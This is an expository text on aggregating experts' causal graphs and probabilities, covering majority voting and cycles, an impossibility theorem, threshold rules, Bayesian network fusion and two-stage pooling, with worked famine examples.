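Majority rule can also produce something that isn't a causal graph. Bradley and colleagues give a second profile for the famine case, in which all three experts accept R→Y but disagree about the other arrows.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y→F | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| F→P | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| P→Y | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

A majority vote on each arrow can produce a loop even when no expert's graph contains one. Suppose Expert 1 thinks that bad harvests cause famine and that famine causes conflict. Expert 2 thinks that famine causes conflict and that conflict causes bad harvests by keeping farmers out of their fields. Expert 3 thinks that conflict causes bad harvests and that bad harvests cause famine. Each of the three arrows has two votes, so the majority's graph runs from harvests to famine to conflict and back to harvests.

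Condorcet found this paradox in elections in the 18th century. Suppose three experts each order the variables from cause to effect. Expert 1 says yield, famine, conflict; expert 2 says famine, conflict, yield; and expert 3 says conflict, yield, famine. A majority then puts yield before famine, famine before conflict, and conflict before yield. According to List, majority voting can produce a contradiction whenever the group votes on three or more statements that cannot all be true together but would be consistent if any one were dropped. This doesn't happen with only two variables, because the only possible loop is an arrow and its reverse. Any two majorities share at least one member, so for both arrows to win, someone would have to accept both, and nobody does.

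### The impossibility theorem

Bradley and colleagues ask whether some other rule would do better, and set four conditions for it:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible profile of acyclic graphs.
- Acyclicity: the group's graph never contains a loop.
- Unbiasedness: whether the group accepts an arrow depends only on who accepts that arrow, and the rule doesn't favour acceptance over rejection. If every member switched sides on an arrow, the group would switch too.
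- Non-dictatorship: there is no fixed person whose graph always becomes the group's.

They prove in their Theorem 1 that no rule meets all four conditions when there are three or more variables. They derive it from Dietrich and List's general 2010 result about judgments on logically connected statements. There is also a short direct proof for causal graphs. Say that a coalition (any set of members) wins an arrow if the group accepts the arrow whenever exactly those members accept it. Unbiasedness makes this well defined, because nothing else can affect the outcome. Now suppose a rule meets the first three conditions.

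1. For any arrow and any coalition S, either S wins the arrow or the people outside S win it, and never both. If S accepts the arrow and the others reject it, the group gives one verdict. If everyone switches sides, unbiasedness requires the opposite verdict.
2. A coalition that wins A→B and a coalition that wins B→A always have a member in common. If they didn't, the first could accept only A→B and the second only B→A. Nobody's graph would have a loop, but the group's would. It follows that the empty coalition never wins anything, so by step 1 the whole group wins every arrow.
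3. Three coalitions that win A→B, B→C and C→A respectively always have a member in common. If they didn't, each coalition could accept its own arrow. No individual would accept all three, but the group would.
4. All arrows have the same winning coalitions. Suppose S wins A→B but not B→C. Then the people outside S win B→C, and the whole group wins C→A. These three coalitions have no common member, which contradicts step 3. The same reasoning with step 2 shows that an arrow and its reverse have the same winning coalitions. By moving to a reverse arrow, or to an arrow that starts where the last one ended, we can get from any arrow to any other.
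5. If S and T are winning coalitions, so is their overlap. Otherwise the people outside the overlap would win, and they would have no member in common with both S and T. Step 3 rules this out, since after step 4 it applies to any three winning coalitions.
6. Take the overlap of all the winning coalitions. There are finitely many, so by step 5 this overlap wins, and by step 2 it contains somebody. Call this person Ana. Everyone except Ana cannot be a winning coalition, because Ana belongs to all of those, so by step 1 Ana wins alone. Any coalition that includes her must also win, because otherwise the people outside it would win without her. The group's graph is therefore always Ana's graph, and she is a dictator.

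In *Graph Aggregation*, Endriss and Grandi (2016) apply the same method to graphs of every kind, including rankings of candidates, attacks between arguments and clusters of data. Their results help to show which condition causes the problem here. Arrow's theorem on combining rankings relies on two requirements. First, a ranking that puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z. Second, a ranking must put one of any two candidates at least as high as the other. Endriss and Grandi show that, for rules that decide each arrow separately and respect unanimous verdicts, requirements like the first leave only rules under which a fixed set of people must all agree on an arrow for it to be included. Adding a requirement like the second reduces that set to one person.

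Acyclicity forbids some combinations of arrows but never requires a group to include an arrow, so Endriss and Grandi's general theorems don't apply to it. In Bradley and colleagues' theorem, unbiasedness can force the group to include one, because if the group rejects an arrow when people disagree about it, the group must accept that arrow when everyone switches sides. The unanimity rule violates this condition. If two experts accept an arrow and one rejects it, the group rejects the arrow, and it would still do so if all three switched sides. The rule meets the theorem's other three conditions and is not a dictatorship.

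*Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) builds a pooled model by voting on each arrow, and concludes from the theorem that no unique voting rule can be chosen. A group has to give up one of the four conditions, and giving up any of them has a drawback.

### Living with loops

A group could accept a graph with a loop, but Bradley and colleagues call this a major departure from the consensus about causation. It also causes a practical problem, because multiplying one factor per variable, as the Markov condition allows, no longer gives proper probabilities.

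Leaving rainfall aside, suppose harvest failure, famine and conflict form a loop in which each is caused by the one before it and matches its cause nine times out of ten. In two of the eight possible combinations, all three variables match, and the product of the factors is 0.9³ = 0.729. In each of the other six, exactly two of the three links are mismatched, and the product is 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009. The total over all eight is 1.512, but probabilities must add up to 1. Rescaling would fix the total, but it would also raise the probability of famine after a failed harvest from the group's 0.9 to about 0.976.

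Giving each variable a date is usually better. If famine this year causes conflict next year, and that conflict lowers the yield the year after, there is no loop, and all three experts in the second profile could be right. But this makes the model larger and gives the experts more arrows to judge.

### Profiles on which majority rule is safe

Dates can also rule out troublesome profiles in advance. Suppose that everyone agrees on the order in which the variables take their values, and that causes must come strictly before their effects. Then every arrow that anyone draws points forward in time. Any threshold rule returns only arrows that somebody drew, so its graph cannot contain a loop, even if one vote is enough to include an arrow. The first famine profile fits such an order, with rainfall and conflict before yield and yield before famine, but no order fits the second profile.

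Bradley and colleagues think experts will plausibly agree on a time order in at least some situations. Rain that falls before a harvest is an easy case. Conflict and famine are harder to order, because each can last for years and the two can overlap. Experts who disagree about which one causes the other may also disagree about which began first.

Majority rule also avoids loops if the members' opinions have what Bradley and colleagues call unidimensional alignment. This means that the members can be arranged from left to right so that, for every arrow, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The accepting side can differ from arrow to arrow. With an odd number of members, the side that includes the middle member is always the majority, so the majority's graph is the middle member's graph, which has no loops. With an even number, the majority's graph contains only the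 arrows that both middle members accept.

The first famine profile passes this test too. With the experts in the order 1, 3, 2, the supporters of P→F are the two on the left and the supporters of P→Y are the two on the right. Expert 3 is in the middle, which is why majority rule returned that expert's graph. The second profile fails because each arrow of the loop has exactly one opponent, who would have to stand at one end of the line. These opponents are three different people, and a line has only two ends.

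A group cannot count on this kind of alignment, because a single arrangement of the people has to work for every possible arrow, and 20 variables allow 380 of them. Discussion may bring opinions into line, but Bradley and colleagues treat that as an empirical question. Alrajeh and colleagues narrow the profiles another way, by merging only models that pass a compatibility test.

### Requiring more than a majority

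A high enough threshold prevents loops without any such agreement. With n people and m variables, a threshold rule always returns an acyclic graph exactly when

k > n(m − 1)/m

To see why this is enough, suppose the group accepted a loop. The loop has at most m arrows, and at most n − k people reject each one, so there are at most m(n − k) rejections. If k is above the bound, that is fewer than n, so at least one person rejects none of the arrows. That person's graph then contains the loop, which contradicts the assumption that everyone's graph is acyclic.

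A lower threshold can let a loop into the shared model. Suppose there are 100 people, four variables and a threshold of 75. The people split into four groups of 25, and each group rejects a different arrow of a four-arrow loop and accepts the other three. Each person's model is then a simple chain, but every arrow in the loop gets 75 votes. In general, with n people, m variables and a lower threshold k, we can divide the people into m groups of at most n − k each and do the same.

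The formula gives these minimum numbers of votes:

| Variables | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 67 |
| 4 | 8 | 76 |
| 10 | 10 | 91 |
| 20 | 10 | 96 |

The bound requires unanimity whenever there are no more people than variables. The three famine experts have four variables, so they need unanimity, which is the rule that left conflict without any arrows.

A result in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Chen and Endriss, 2017) largely rules out finding a better rule for small panels. The paper's graphs show which arguments attack which others, but the proof uses only the graphs' lack of loops, so it also applies to causal graphs. The result covers any rule that decides each arrow based only on who accepts it and applies the same standard to every arrow. If such a rule always preserves acyclicity and there are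 at least as many variables as people, then at least one person has a veto over every arrow.

The proof starts from the same idea as the one about Ana. Any m winning coalitions must have a common member, because otherwise each could support one arrow of a loop with m arrows. Suppose that nobody belonged to every winning coalition. We could then start with the whole group and go through winning coalitions one at a time, removing everyone outside the current coalition and always choosing one that removes at least one more person. Nobody would be left after at most n coalitions. But n is no larger than m, so these coalitions must have a common member, which is a contradiction. Somebody must therefore belong to every winning coalition, and no arrow can pass without that person's vote.

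Chen and Endriss note that the result fails if the standard for accepting an arrow can differ between arrows. In their example, two people vote on two arrows, and the rule accepts A→B if either person votes for it but accepts B→A only if both do. The group never accepts both arrows, and neither person alone can block A→B.

The same trick modestly lowers the threshold for some arrows in larger groups. Suppose that 100 people with four variables agree on a provisional order and require unanimity for any arrow that goes against it. Every loop must contain at least one such arrow, which nobody rejects if the group has accepted it. If each of the other arrows, of which there are at most three, needs 67 votes, they get at most 99 rejections in total, so somebody would have to accept the whole loop. The threshold for arrows that follow the order can therefore fall from 76 to 67, but the group has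 to favour one causal direction before anyone votes.

High thresholds do the most harm when the group moves on to probabilities. If 70 of 100 experts think that conflict causes famine directly and the threshold is 76, the group's graph leaves out the arrow P→F. The pooled probabilities then have to fit that omission, whatever the experts think. An unnecessary arrow does less harm, because it has no effect if the pooled probabilities make famine equally likely with and without conflict at any given yield. An agency therefore has a reason to prefer low thresholds, but avoiding loops calls for higher ones. Bradley and colleagues leave this trade-off as an open problem.

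### Deciding arrows in order, or appointing someone

A group can keep majority voting if it lets earlier decisions limit later ones. Under a sequential priority rule, the group considers the arrows in a fixed order and takes a majority vote on each, unless the arrows it has already accepted determine the result. It rejects any arrow that would complete a loop without voting on it.

In the second famine profile, the order of the votes determines which graph the group adopts. If the votes on Y→F and F→P come first, both pass, P→Y is excluded because it would complete the loop, and the group adopts expert 1's graph. If F→P and P→Y come first, the group adopts expert 2's graph, and if P→Y and Y→F come first, it adopts expert 3's. The agency would act differently in each case. According to expert 1's graph, guaranteeing the harvest prevents famine but brokering a peace does not. In expert 2's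 graph, famine has no causes among the four variables, so neither helps. In expert 3's graph, both do. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose among these results without changing anybody's mind.

Taking the best-supported judgments first would be easier to defend than using an arbitrary order, but here all three disputed arrows have equal support. Distance-based rules don't need an order, because they select the acyclic graph with the smallest total difference from the members' graphs.

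The group could instead appoint a trusted expert to draw the graph. Bradley and colleagues suggest that this may sometimes be an acceptable compromise if everyone contributes to the probabilities afterwards. Appointing an expert guarantees an acyclic graph but ignores what the other members know about which arrows belong in it.

A milder version gives some people a veto. Tohmé and colleagues pointed out in 2008, as Endriss and Grandi report, that such rules also preserve acyclicity. The agency could accept an arrow when a majority accepts it and one named expert does too. The group's graph then contains only arrows from that expert's graph, so it can't contain a loop. If expert 2 holds the veto in the first famine profile, the result is R→Y→F with P→Y added. Unlike a dictator, expert 2 can't add an arrow that most of the others reject, but can block the direct effect of conflict that both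 of the others accept.

Endriss and Grandi also describe rules that choose a representative based on everyone's graphs, for example the member whose graph is closest to the majority's. Such a rule is not a dictatorship, because the representative can change with the profile. Choosing the closest member gives a sensible answer in the first famine profile, where expert 3's graph matches the majority's exactly. In the second, all three experts' graphs are equally close, since each leaves out one arrow of the loop, so the agency has to break the tie in some other way.

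### When everyone agrees on the effect but not the route

Voting on arrows can cause another problem even when there is no danger of a loop. Bradley and colleagues describe a group whose members all think that V₁ affects V₂ but disagree about what comes in between. Some think the path goes through V₃, others V₄, and others V₅. Only a small minority supports any one arrow, so majority rule rejects them all. The group's graph then implies that V₁ has no effect on V₂, which nobody believes.

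Suppose three experts agree that conflict causes famine. One thinks it does so by closing roads, a second by emptying the fields, and a third by destroying the value of money. Each path has two arrows, so six arrows get one vote each. A majority vote removes them all, and the combined model predicts that a peace agreement would do nothing to prevent famine. Asking more experts might not help. If 100 experts were spread evenly over ten such paths, every arrow would get only ten votes.

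The result also depends on how much detail the model includes. If the agency had left out roads, fields and money, all three experts would have drawn P→F, and the arrow would have passed unanimously. Including those variables gave the experts more ways to disagree about how P affects F, and the vote then produced a model in which P has no effect on F.

The union rule would keep all three paths here, but in other profiles it can easily produce a loop, even if only two people disagree about the direction of a single arrow. Bradley and colleagues don't propose a solution, but they use the case to show why a group might want to look at more than the separate votes on each arrow.

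One possible remedy is to vote instead on whether V influences W, meaning that there is a path of arrows from V to W. The three experts would then all agree that conflict influences famine, and the group could record this without deciding which path is right.

If rainfall influences yield and yield influences famine, then rainfall influences famine, because we can join the two paths. The group's judgments about influence must also be transitive in this way. Suppose a rule decides each claim of influence separately, accepts any claim that everyone accepts and rejects any claim that nobody accepts. Endriss and Grandi's theorem implies that if there are at least three variables and the rule always gives transitive judgments, it must be an oligarchy. In an oligarchy, the group accepts a claim exactly when every member of some fixed set of people accepts it.

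Suppose one winning coalition thinks that x influences y, and another thinks that y influences z. Only the people in both coalitions need to think that x influences z. Since the group accepts the first two claims, it has to accept the third, so the overlap of the two coalitions must be able to win by itself. Repeatedly taking overlaps leads to a smallest winning coalition, whose members are the oligarchs. If the group wants to treat everyone equally, the oligarchs have to be the whole group, which leaves only unanimity.

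Unanimity works better for influence than it did for arrows. In the first famine profile, all three experts accept that rainfall influences yield and famine, that yield influences famine, and that conflict influences famine. They don't all accept that conflict influences yield, so the group leaves that claim out. The group's model now includes conflict again, and no expert has to accept a claim they reject.

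But the agency still needs a causal graph to predict the effects of its interventions, and a list of influences doesn't determine one. The graph with the fewest arrows that produces exactly these influences is expert 1's, R→Y→F with P→F added. It makes conflict and yield independent, although experts 2 and 3 think that conflict disrupts farming. It also implies that conflict would still cause famine if the agency guaranteed the harvest, which expert 2 denies. Experts 2 and 3 would therefore reject the graph, even though all three experts accepted every influence on the list.

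## Computing a consensus graph and its strengths

A group can avoid loops by choosing its whole graph at once instead of voting on each arrow separately. The group then needs the strengths of the arrows, which are the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes, such as how likely famine is after a bad harvest.

### The graph with the fewest disagreements

A distance-based rule chooses the acyclic graph that differs least, in total, from the members' graphs. Bradley and colleagues suggest using the Hamming distance, the number of possible arrows that appear in one graph but not the other. A dispute about direction counts twice, because someone who draws P→F and someone who draws F→P disagree about two arrows.

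We can add up the disagreements one arrow at a time. If v of the n members accept an arrow, including it creates n − v disagreements and leaving it out creates v. The best graph therefore includes the arrows that a majority accepts, unless they form a loop. To break a loop, the group has to drop an arrow that most members accept, which adds 2v − n disagreements. Suppose 100 experts give the three arrows of a loop 70, 60 and 55 votes. Dropping the first would add 40 disagreements, the second 20 and the third 10, so the rule drops the arrow with 55 votes.

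In the second famine profile, the majority's arrows form a loop from yield to famine to conflict and back to yield, and two of the three experts support each arrow. The majority's graph has three disagreements with the experts, and dropping any one arrow to break the loop raises the total to four. The three graphs this can produce are the experts' own, and they are tied, so the group needs another rule to choose between them.

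The rule also doesn't help when people agree that one thing causes another but not on how. Suppose again that three experts trace the path from conflict to famine, one through roads, one through fields and one through money. Only one expert has drawn each of the six arrows. A graph with no arrows has six disagreements with the experts in total, and any expert's own graph has eight, so the rule returns the empty graph. Peña (2011), in *Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures*, mentions another definition, from computational biology, in which the consensus graph is the acyclic graph that keeps the most arrows from the members' graphs. This would keep all six arrows, but it would also keep an arrow that only one person in a hundred had drawn, as long as it didn't complete a loop.

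Finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every loop is called the feedback arc set problem. Peña notes that it is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method for every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The distance-based rule is at least as hard. For any directed graph in which no two variables have arrows both ways, we can build a group with two people for each arrow A→B. One orders the variables A, B and then the rest. The other puts the rest first, in the opposite order, and then A and B. Each person accepts the graph's arrows that fit their order. Both accept A→B, and exactly one of them accepts each of the other arrows. Every arrow therefore gets one vote more than half, and the group has to solve the feedback arc set problem for the whole graph.

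This is not an obstacle for a model of ordinary size. Every acyclic graph fits some order of the variables, and the penalty for placing a variable last depends only on which variables come before it. A computer can therefore find the best order for small sets of variables and build up to larger ones. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, which a computer can handle easily.

### Fusing graphs by the independencies they share

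Fusion, which comes from research on combining expert systems, instead looks for a graph that is as simple as possible while implying only the independences that every member's graph implies. The graphs in this research usually belong to Bayesian networks, which consist of an acyclic graph and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable.

In 1992 Matzkevich and Abramson published a fusion algorithm that, as Pennock and Wellman describe it, transfers arrows one at a time from one graph to another and reverses those that conflict with the order of the variables so far. In 1993 they proved that finding the combined graph with the fewest arrows is NP-hard, or at least as hard as feedback arc set. They also proposed a shortcut, which still underlies current methods:

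1. Choose an order for the variables.
2. Redraw each member's graph so that all its arrows follow the order, adding only the arrows needed to avoid implying any new independence.
3. Keep every arrow that appears in any of the redrawn graphs.

We can reverse an arrow A→B without implying a new independence if we first add arrows so that A and B have the same other direct causes. If rainfall (R) and conflict (P) both affect the yield (Y), reversing P→Y requires a new arrow R→P. Rainfall and conflict become dependent once we know the yield, and a graph that puts the yield before conflict needs an arrow between them to represent that dependence.

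Here is the second famine profile, redrawn in the order rainfall, yield, conflict, famine.

| | Original graph | Redrawn graph |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | R→Y, Y→F, F→P | R→Y, Y→P, Y→F, P→F |
| Expert 2 | R→Y, F→P, P→Y | R→Y, R→P, Y→P, P→F |
| Expert 3 | R→Y, P→Y, Y→F | R→Y, R→P, Y→P, Y→F |

The fused graph has five arrows: R→Y, R→P, Y→P, Y→F and P→F. It implies that rainfall and famine are independent once yield and conflict are known, which is the only independence all three experts accept. If we had used the order rainfall, famine, yield, conflict, the fused graph would have had all six possible arrows and implied no independence.

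The sequence of reversals also matters. For expert 2, reversing F→P and then P→Y gives the four arrows in the table, while reversing P→Y first leads to all six. Peña found a mistake of this kind in Matzkevich and Abramson's methods for redrawing a graph, which didn't specify which variable to pick at one step. In a five-variable example, one permissible choice produced the right graph and another lost an independence unnecessarily. He corrected the step and proved that the new version works. He also proved that, for a given order, keeping every redrawn arrow gives the fused graph that needs the fewest probabilities. But finding the best order is NP-hard, and the best fused graph may not be unique. In one of his examples, two graphs with four variables have two equally good fusions that imply different independencies.

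The main practical problem is that fused graphs have too many arrows. Torrijos, Gámez and Puerta (2024), in *Structural Fusion of Bayesian Networks with Limited Treewidth Using Genetic Algorithms*, fused three simple five-variable graphs and got a graph with nine of the ten possible arrows. They therefore searched for a similar graph with limited treewidth, which they define as the number of variables in the largest probability table needed to calculate with the model.

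This still lets one unusual graph decide the result. Torrijos, Gámez and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Algorithms for Tractable Bayesian Network Fusion via Pre-Fusion Edge Pruning*, give an example with 99 identical sparse graphs and one dense graph. Fusion keeps only the independencies that all 100 graphs share, so it essentially returns the dense graph. They instead minimise the average distance to the members' own graphs, which is again a distance-based rule. In their example, this reduces the average distance from 5.94 to 0.06.

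Torrijos and colleagues tested their method on sets of 10, 30 and 50 graphs, using artificial networks with 10 to 50 variables and seven real ones with 20 to 56. Their most consistent algorithm took an average of about 50 seconds on the artificial networks and 160 seconds on the real ones. It took nearly half an hour with a measure of distance that required more computation. They then tried to estimate probabilities for the real networks. This failed in 280 of 551 test settings with ordinary fusion and in 4 with the new algorithm.

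These tests may be easier than combining the views of real experts, because the graphs in each set were random variations on a single network, with three changes for every four variables. Fusing graphs from experts who disagree systematically, for instance about the direction of a long chain, might produce even denser graphs.

### A recipe for the logarithmic pool

Pennock and Wellman give a different method, for groups that combine probabilities with the logarithmic pool. Its first three steps build the combined Markov network described in the section on averaging, and the last two turn it into a graph with arrows. The example below applies the method to the first famine profile, in which everyone accepts R→Y→F, expert 1 adds P→F, expert 2 adds P→Y and expert 3 adds both.

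1. **Join the parents of each node.** A variable's parents are its direct causes. Expert 1 has yield and conflict as parents of famine, so we draw a line between them. Expert 2 has rainfall and conflict as parents of yield, so we join those. Expert 3's graph needs the line between rainfall and conflict, and already has an arrow between yield and conflict.
2. **Drop the directions.** Each graph becomes a network of plain lines.
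3. **Take the union.** The combined network has every line that appears in any of the three. Only rainfall and famine are not joined.
4. **Triangulate.** Wherever four or more variables form a ring with no shortcut across it, we add lines until there is one. This network has no such ring. If it did, whichever variable came last in the ring would have two unconnected parents, and the arrows would imply an independence that the lines don't.
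5. **Restore the directions.** We put the variables in an order that fits the triangulation, such as rainfall, yield, conflict, famine, and point each line towards the later variable.

The result is R→Y, R→P, Y→P, Y→F and P→F. Ordinary fusion would return expert 3's four-arrow graph for this profile, because all three graphs fit the same order and expert 3's contains the other two. The recipe adds the extra arrow between rainfall and conflict because the logarithmic pool may make these two variables dependent even though all three experts think they are independent.

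Pennock and Wellman claim only that their graphs can represent the pooled probabilities, not that the graphs are correct or as small as possible. For a linear pool, the graph would generally need an arrow between every pair of variables. Even with a suitable graph, answering questions about the pooled probabilities can take a long time, and *Graphical Models for Groups* proves that it is NP-hard for both pools.

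### Fusion ignores the direction of causation

A fused graph summarizes what the members believe about independence, even though it looks like a causal graph. Neither X→Y nor Y→X implies any independencies, so if every expert thinks that conflict causes famine, a graph in which famine causes conflict is an equally good fusion of their views. If half the experts think that conflict causes famine and half think the reverse, fusion treats them as agreeing.

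The same thing happens with chains. If one expert accepts R→Y→F and another accepts F→Y→R, fusion can return either chain, depending on the order of the variables. It can also return a graph in which the yield causes both rainfall and famine, which neither expert believes. Torrijos and colleagues' distance-based version has the same limitation, because they measure distance after joining parents and dropping directions, which makes the distance between X→Y and Y→X zero.

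This is reasonable for predicting one variable from another, since an arrow in either direction can represent the same probabilities, but it is a serious flaw if the group wants to intervene. In the second famine profile, the fused graph contains an arrow from rainfall to conflict (R→P), which no expert drew. Changing the order wouldn't remove the connection, because the three experts share no independence between rainfall and conflict, so the graph has to join the two. An agency that read the arrows causally would expect rainfall to affect conflict even if it held the yield fixed, which all three experts deny.

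A group can prevent these mistakes by using a time order that every member's graph already follows. Nobody then has to reverse or add an arrow, and step 3 keeps every arrow that anyone drew. This is the union rule from the previous section, so when a group can trust the directions, fusion produces the same graph as counting votes with a threshold of one.

### Pooling the strengths separately

Suppose the group has settled on a causal graph by some method that respects directions. Bradley and colleagues then propose pooling the probabilities one piece at a time. They call the whole procedure two-stage aggregation, with the graph as the first stage and the probabilities as the second. Their example is a group that has agreed on R→Y, Y→P, Y→F and P→F, so that the yield affects conflict and both affect famine. By the Markov condition,

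Pr(R, Y, P, F) = Pr(R) × Pr(Y | R) × Pr(P | Y) × Pr(F | Y, P)

The group pools the experts' probabilities for rainfall, then their probabilities for the yield given each level of rainfall, and so on through the list. It can use a linear or a logarithmic pool for each. It then multiplies the pooled probabilities to get the probability of any combination of values.

This method extends the idea of averaging drought and conflict separately, then multiplying the results, to a whole graph. It therefore preserves every causal independence that the experts share, as long as the agreed graph reflects it. An independence that holds only because someone's numbers happen to cancel out may not survive, but the group has less reason to preserve it.

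Unlike a single linear pool, the procedure also lets the agency weight experts by subject. It can rely mostly on the climatologist for Pr(R), the agriculturalist for Pr(Y | R) and the political scientist for Pr(P | Y). The agency could use only the relevant specialist for each variable, though Bradley and colleagues point out that consulting several competent people can help.

Experts also have fewer and easier questions to answer. If each of the four variables has two possible values, there are 16 combinations, and an expert would have to give 15 probabilities to cover them all (the last follows because they sum to 1). The example graph needs nine (one for rainfall, two for yield, two for conflict and four for famine). An expert will probably also find it easier to judge how likely conflict is after a bad harvest than how likely heavy rain, a poor harvest, little conflict and a severe famine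 are to occur together.

The saving grows quickly with the size of the model. A model of twenty yes-or-no variables, each with at most three direct causes, needs at most 160 numbers, compared with 1,048,575 for all the combinations. But the saving depends on the graph having few arrows. A four-variable graph with every possible arrow needs 15 numbers, as many as for all the combinations, which is another reason to avoid dense fused graphs.

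### When reversing an arrow changes the answer

Pennock and Wellman object to pooling each table separately. They consider two equally weighted experts who agree on the graph A→B but not on the probabilities.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability of B if A occurs | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Probability of B if A doesn't occur | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

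The group's probability that both events occur is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.300. Now both experts redraw the arrow as B→A without changing their probability for any combination of events. Expert 1 gives B a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56, and expert 2 gives it 0.70. Given B, expert 1's probability for A is 0.08/0.56, or about 0.143, and expert 2's is 0.64/0.70, or about 0.914. The averages are 0.63 for B and about 0.529 for A given B, and their product is 0.333. (Averaging the experts' probabilities for "A and B" directly gives a third answer, 0.36.)

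Pennock and Wellman's Proposition 2 shows that this isn't limited to averaging. Suppose the group's probabilities depend only on the experts' probabilities for combinations of events, not on how the experts draw their arrows. Then no rule can pool each table entry separately, adopt the experts' probabilities whenever they all agree, and avoid having a dictator.

The proof requires that the variables can be put in any order. If A comes first, the group must pool the experts' probabilities for A to get its own. If A comes last, the group must pool the experts' conditional probabilities to get its probability for A given everything else. Both methods must give the same answer. The linear pool satisfies the first requirement and the logarithmic pool satisfies the second, but an earlier theorem by Dalkey shows that only a dictatorship satisfies both while respecting unanimity.

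A defender of two-stage aggregation can reply that experts who think A causes B would be wrong to draw B→A, even if both graphs fit the same probabilities. The proposition assumes that the arrows carry no information beyond those probabilities, whereas two-stage aggregation uses the causal graph as a separate input.

The reply works well when everyone agrees on the direction. Suppose an onlooker thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right. Seeing A happen is evidence for expert 2, who thought A likely, so the onlooker's probability of B rises to 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72. If somebody intervenes to bring A about, the onlooker learns nothing about which expert is right, and the probability of B is (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6. The average in the table is therefore the right probability for this onlooker to use when predicting the effect of an intervention. In the reversed graph, A has no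 effect on B, and the probability of B would be 0.63 whether or not someone brought A about. Because the two graphs make different predictions, it isn't a fault that they lead to different pooled models.

The reply is weaker if the group chose the direction by a narrow vote, because one changed vote could move the probability of "A and B" from 0.300 to 0.333, even if nobody changed their mind about how likely any combination was. It doesn't help a group that got its graph by fusion or from Pennock and Wellman's recipe, because the directions in those graphs aren't causal claims.

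A version of the problem also arises without reversing any arrows. Suppose two experts agree that conflict can cause famine only by ruining the harvest. Expert 1 thinks that conflict ruins the harvest with probability 0.9 and that a ruined harvest leads to famine with probability 0.9. Expert 2 puts both at 0.1. If the model includes the harvest, the group averages each link to 0.5 and concludes that conflict leads to famine with probability 0.25. If the model leaves the harvest out, expert 1 thinks that conflict leads to famine with probability 0.81, expert 2 puts it at 0.01, and the average is 0.41.

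The experts' causal beliefs are the same in both cases. As with the coin and the rain in Riga, the right figure depends on whether an expert who is right about one question is more likely to be right about the other. Multiplying the averages assumes not, which makes sense if the first link is a matter for soldiers and the second for nutritionists. If one expert knows the region better, 0.41 is the more sensible figure. Fixing the graph therefore doesn't settle how to pool the strengths.

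### What to ask someone who rejects the agreed arrow

Some members may disagree with the group's graph. Suppose the group has agreed that bad harvests cause conflict, and now asks each member for the probability of conflict given a bad harvest. One expert, Maria, thinks that conflict causes bad harvests and that harvests have no effect on conflict. Bradley and colleagues distinguish three ways she could understand the question.

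On the evidential reading, she says how likely conflict is in a year once she learns that its harvest was bad. Suppose she thinks that 20 years in 100 have conflict, and that the harvest is bad in 16 of those 20 and in 16 of the other 80. Half of the 32 years with bad harvests then have conflict, so her answer is 50%. For a good harvest, it is 4/68, or about 6%.

On the causal reading, she gives the probability of conflict if someone intervened to make the harvest bad. In her graph, intervening on the harvest doesn't affect conflict, so she answers 20% whether the harvest is made bad or good.

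The difference affects the group's plans. Suppose two other experts each put the probability of conflict at 60% after a bad harvest and 10% after a good one, and all three experts have equal weight.

| | Maria answers evidentially | Maria answers causally |
|---|---|---|
| Group's probability of conflict after a bad harvest | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Group's probability of conflict after a good harvest | 8.6% | 13.3% |
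| Predicted reduction in conflict from turning a bad harvest into a good one | 48 points | 33 points |

If Maria answers evidentially, the group counts her as thinking that harvests have a large effect on conflict, when she thinks they have none. The causal reading is therefore better if the agency wants to know what protecting the harvest would do. The evidential reading is better for forecasting. Maria thinks bad harvests and conflict occur together in 16% of years, and her evidential answers reproduce this, since 32% × 50% = 16%. Her causal answers would give only 32% × 20% = 6.4%. An agency that wants both forecasts and plans may need to ask her both questions and keep two sets of numbers.

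Not every disagreement about the graph causes this difficulty. The two readings give the same answer if the variable's agreed causes include every cause the expert accepts and no variable the expert thinks it affects. In the first famine profile, expert 2 rejects the majority's arrow from conflict to famine but can still answer unambiguously by giving famine the same probability with and without conflict at each level of yield. The answers can differ when the group has reversed an expert's arrow, as in Maria's case, or has left out a cause the expert thinks is important. This is another reason to prefer a low threshold for accepting arrows.

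On the hypothetical reading, Maria supposes that the group's graph is correct and gives her probabilities on that basis. This fits the way the group will use her answer, but Bradley and colleagues say it is unclear whether her own graph and probabilities determine what she should answer. She might keep her belief that bad harvests and conflict often occur together, attribute this pattern to the effect of harvests on conflict, and again say 50%. Or she might keep her belief that hungry farmers rarely take up arms and give a much lower figure. The group won't know which of these beliefs her number reflects unless it asks what she held fixed.

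## Merging the equations of compatible models

Two people's causal models can differ without contradicting each other. One person may think that rainfall affects famine, while another thinks that rainfall affects the harvest and the harvest affects famine. A vote on arrows counts this as a disagreement, although the second person may just be giving more detail. Alrajeh and colleagues instead compare two models' equations for each variable that they share. If, for every shared variable, one of the models contains all the information in the other, the models are compatible and can share a single set of equations. Alrajeh and colleagues don't merge incompatible models.

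### When one model dominates another

Suppose Nadia and Tom both treat rainfall (R) as an outside factor. Nadia thinks rainfall determines the harvest (Y) and the harvest determines whether there is a famine (F). Her equations are Y = R and F = 1 − Y, where 1 stands for good rain, a good harvest or a famine. Tom leaves out the harvest and writes F = 1 − R. He also includes migration (G) and thinks people leave whenever there is a famine, so G = F.

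In Alrajeh and colleagues' terms, a model M₁ dominates another model M₂ on a shared variable C if it meets three conditions:

1. The direct causes of C in M₂ are exactly the variables of M₂ from which a path in M₁ leads to C without going through another variable of M₂.
2. Every path in M₁ from an outside factor to C goes through one of those direct causes.
3. If we set all the other shared variables to the same values in both models, C takes the same value in both, whatever the outside factors are.

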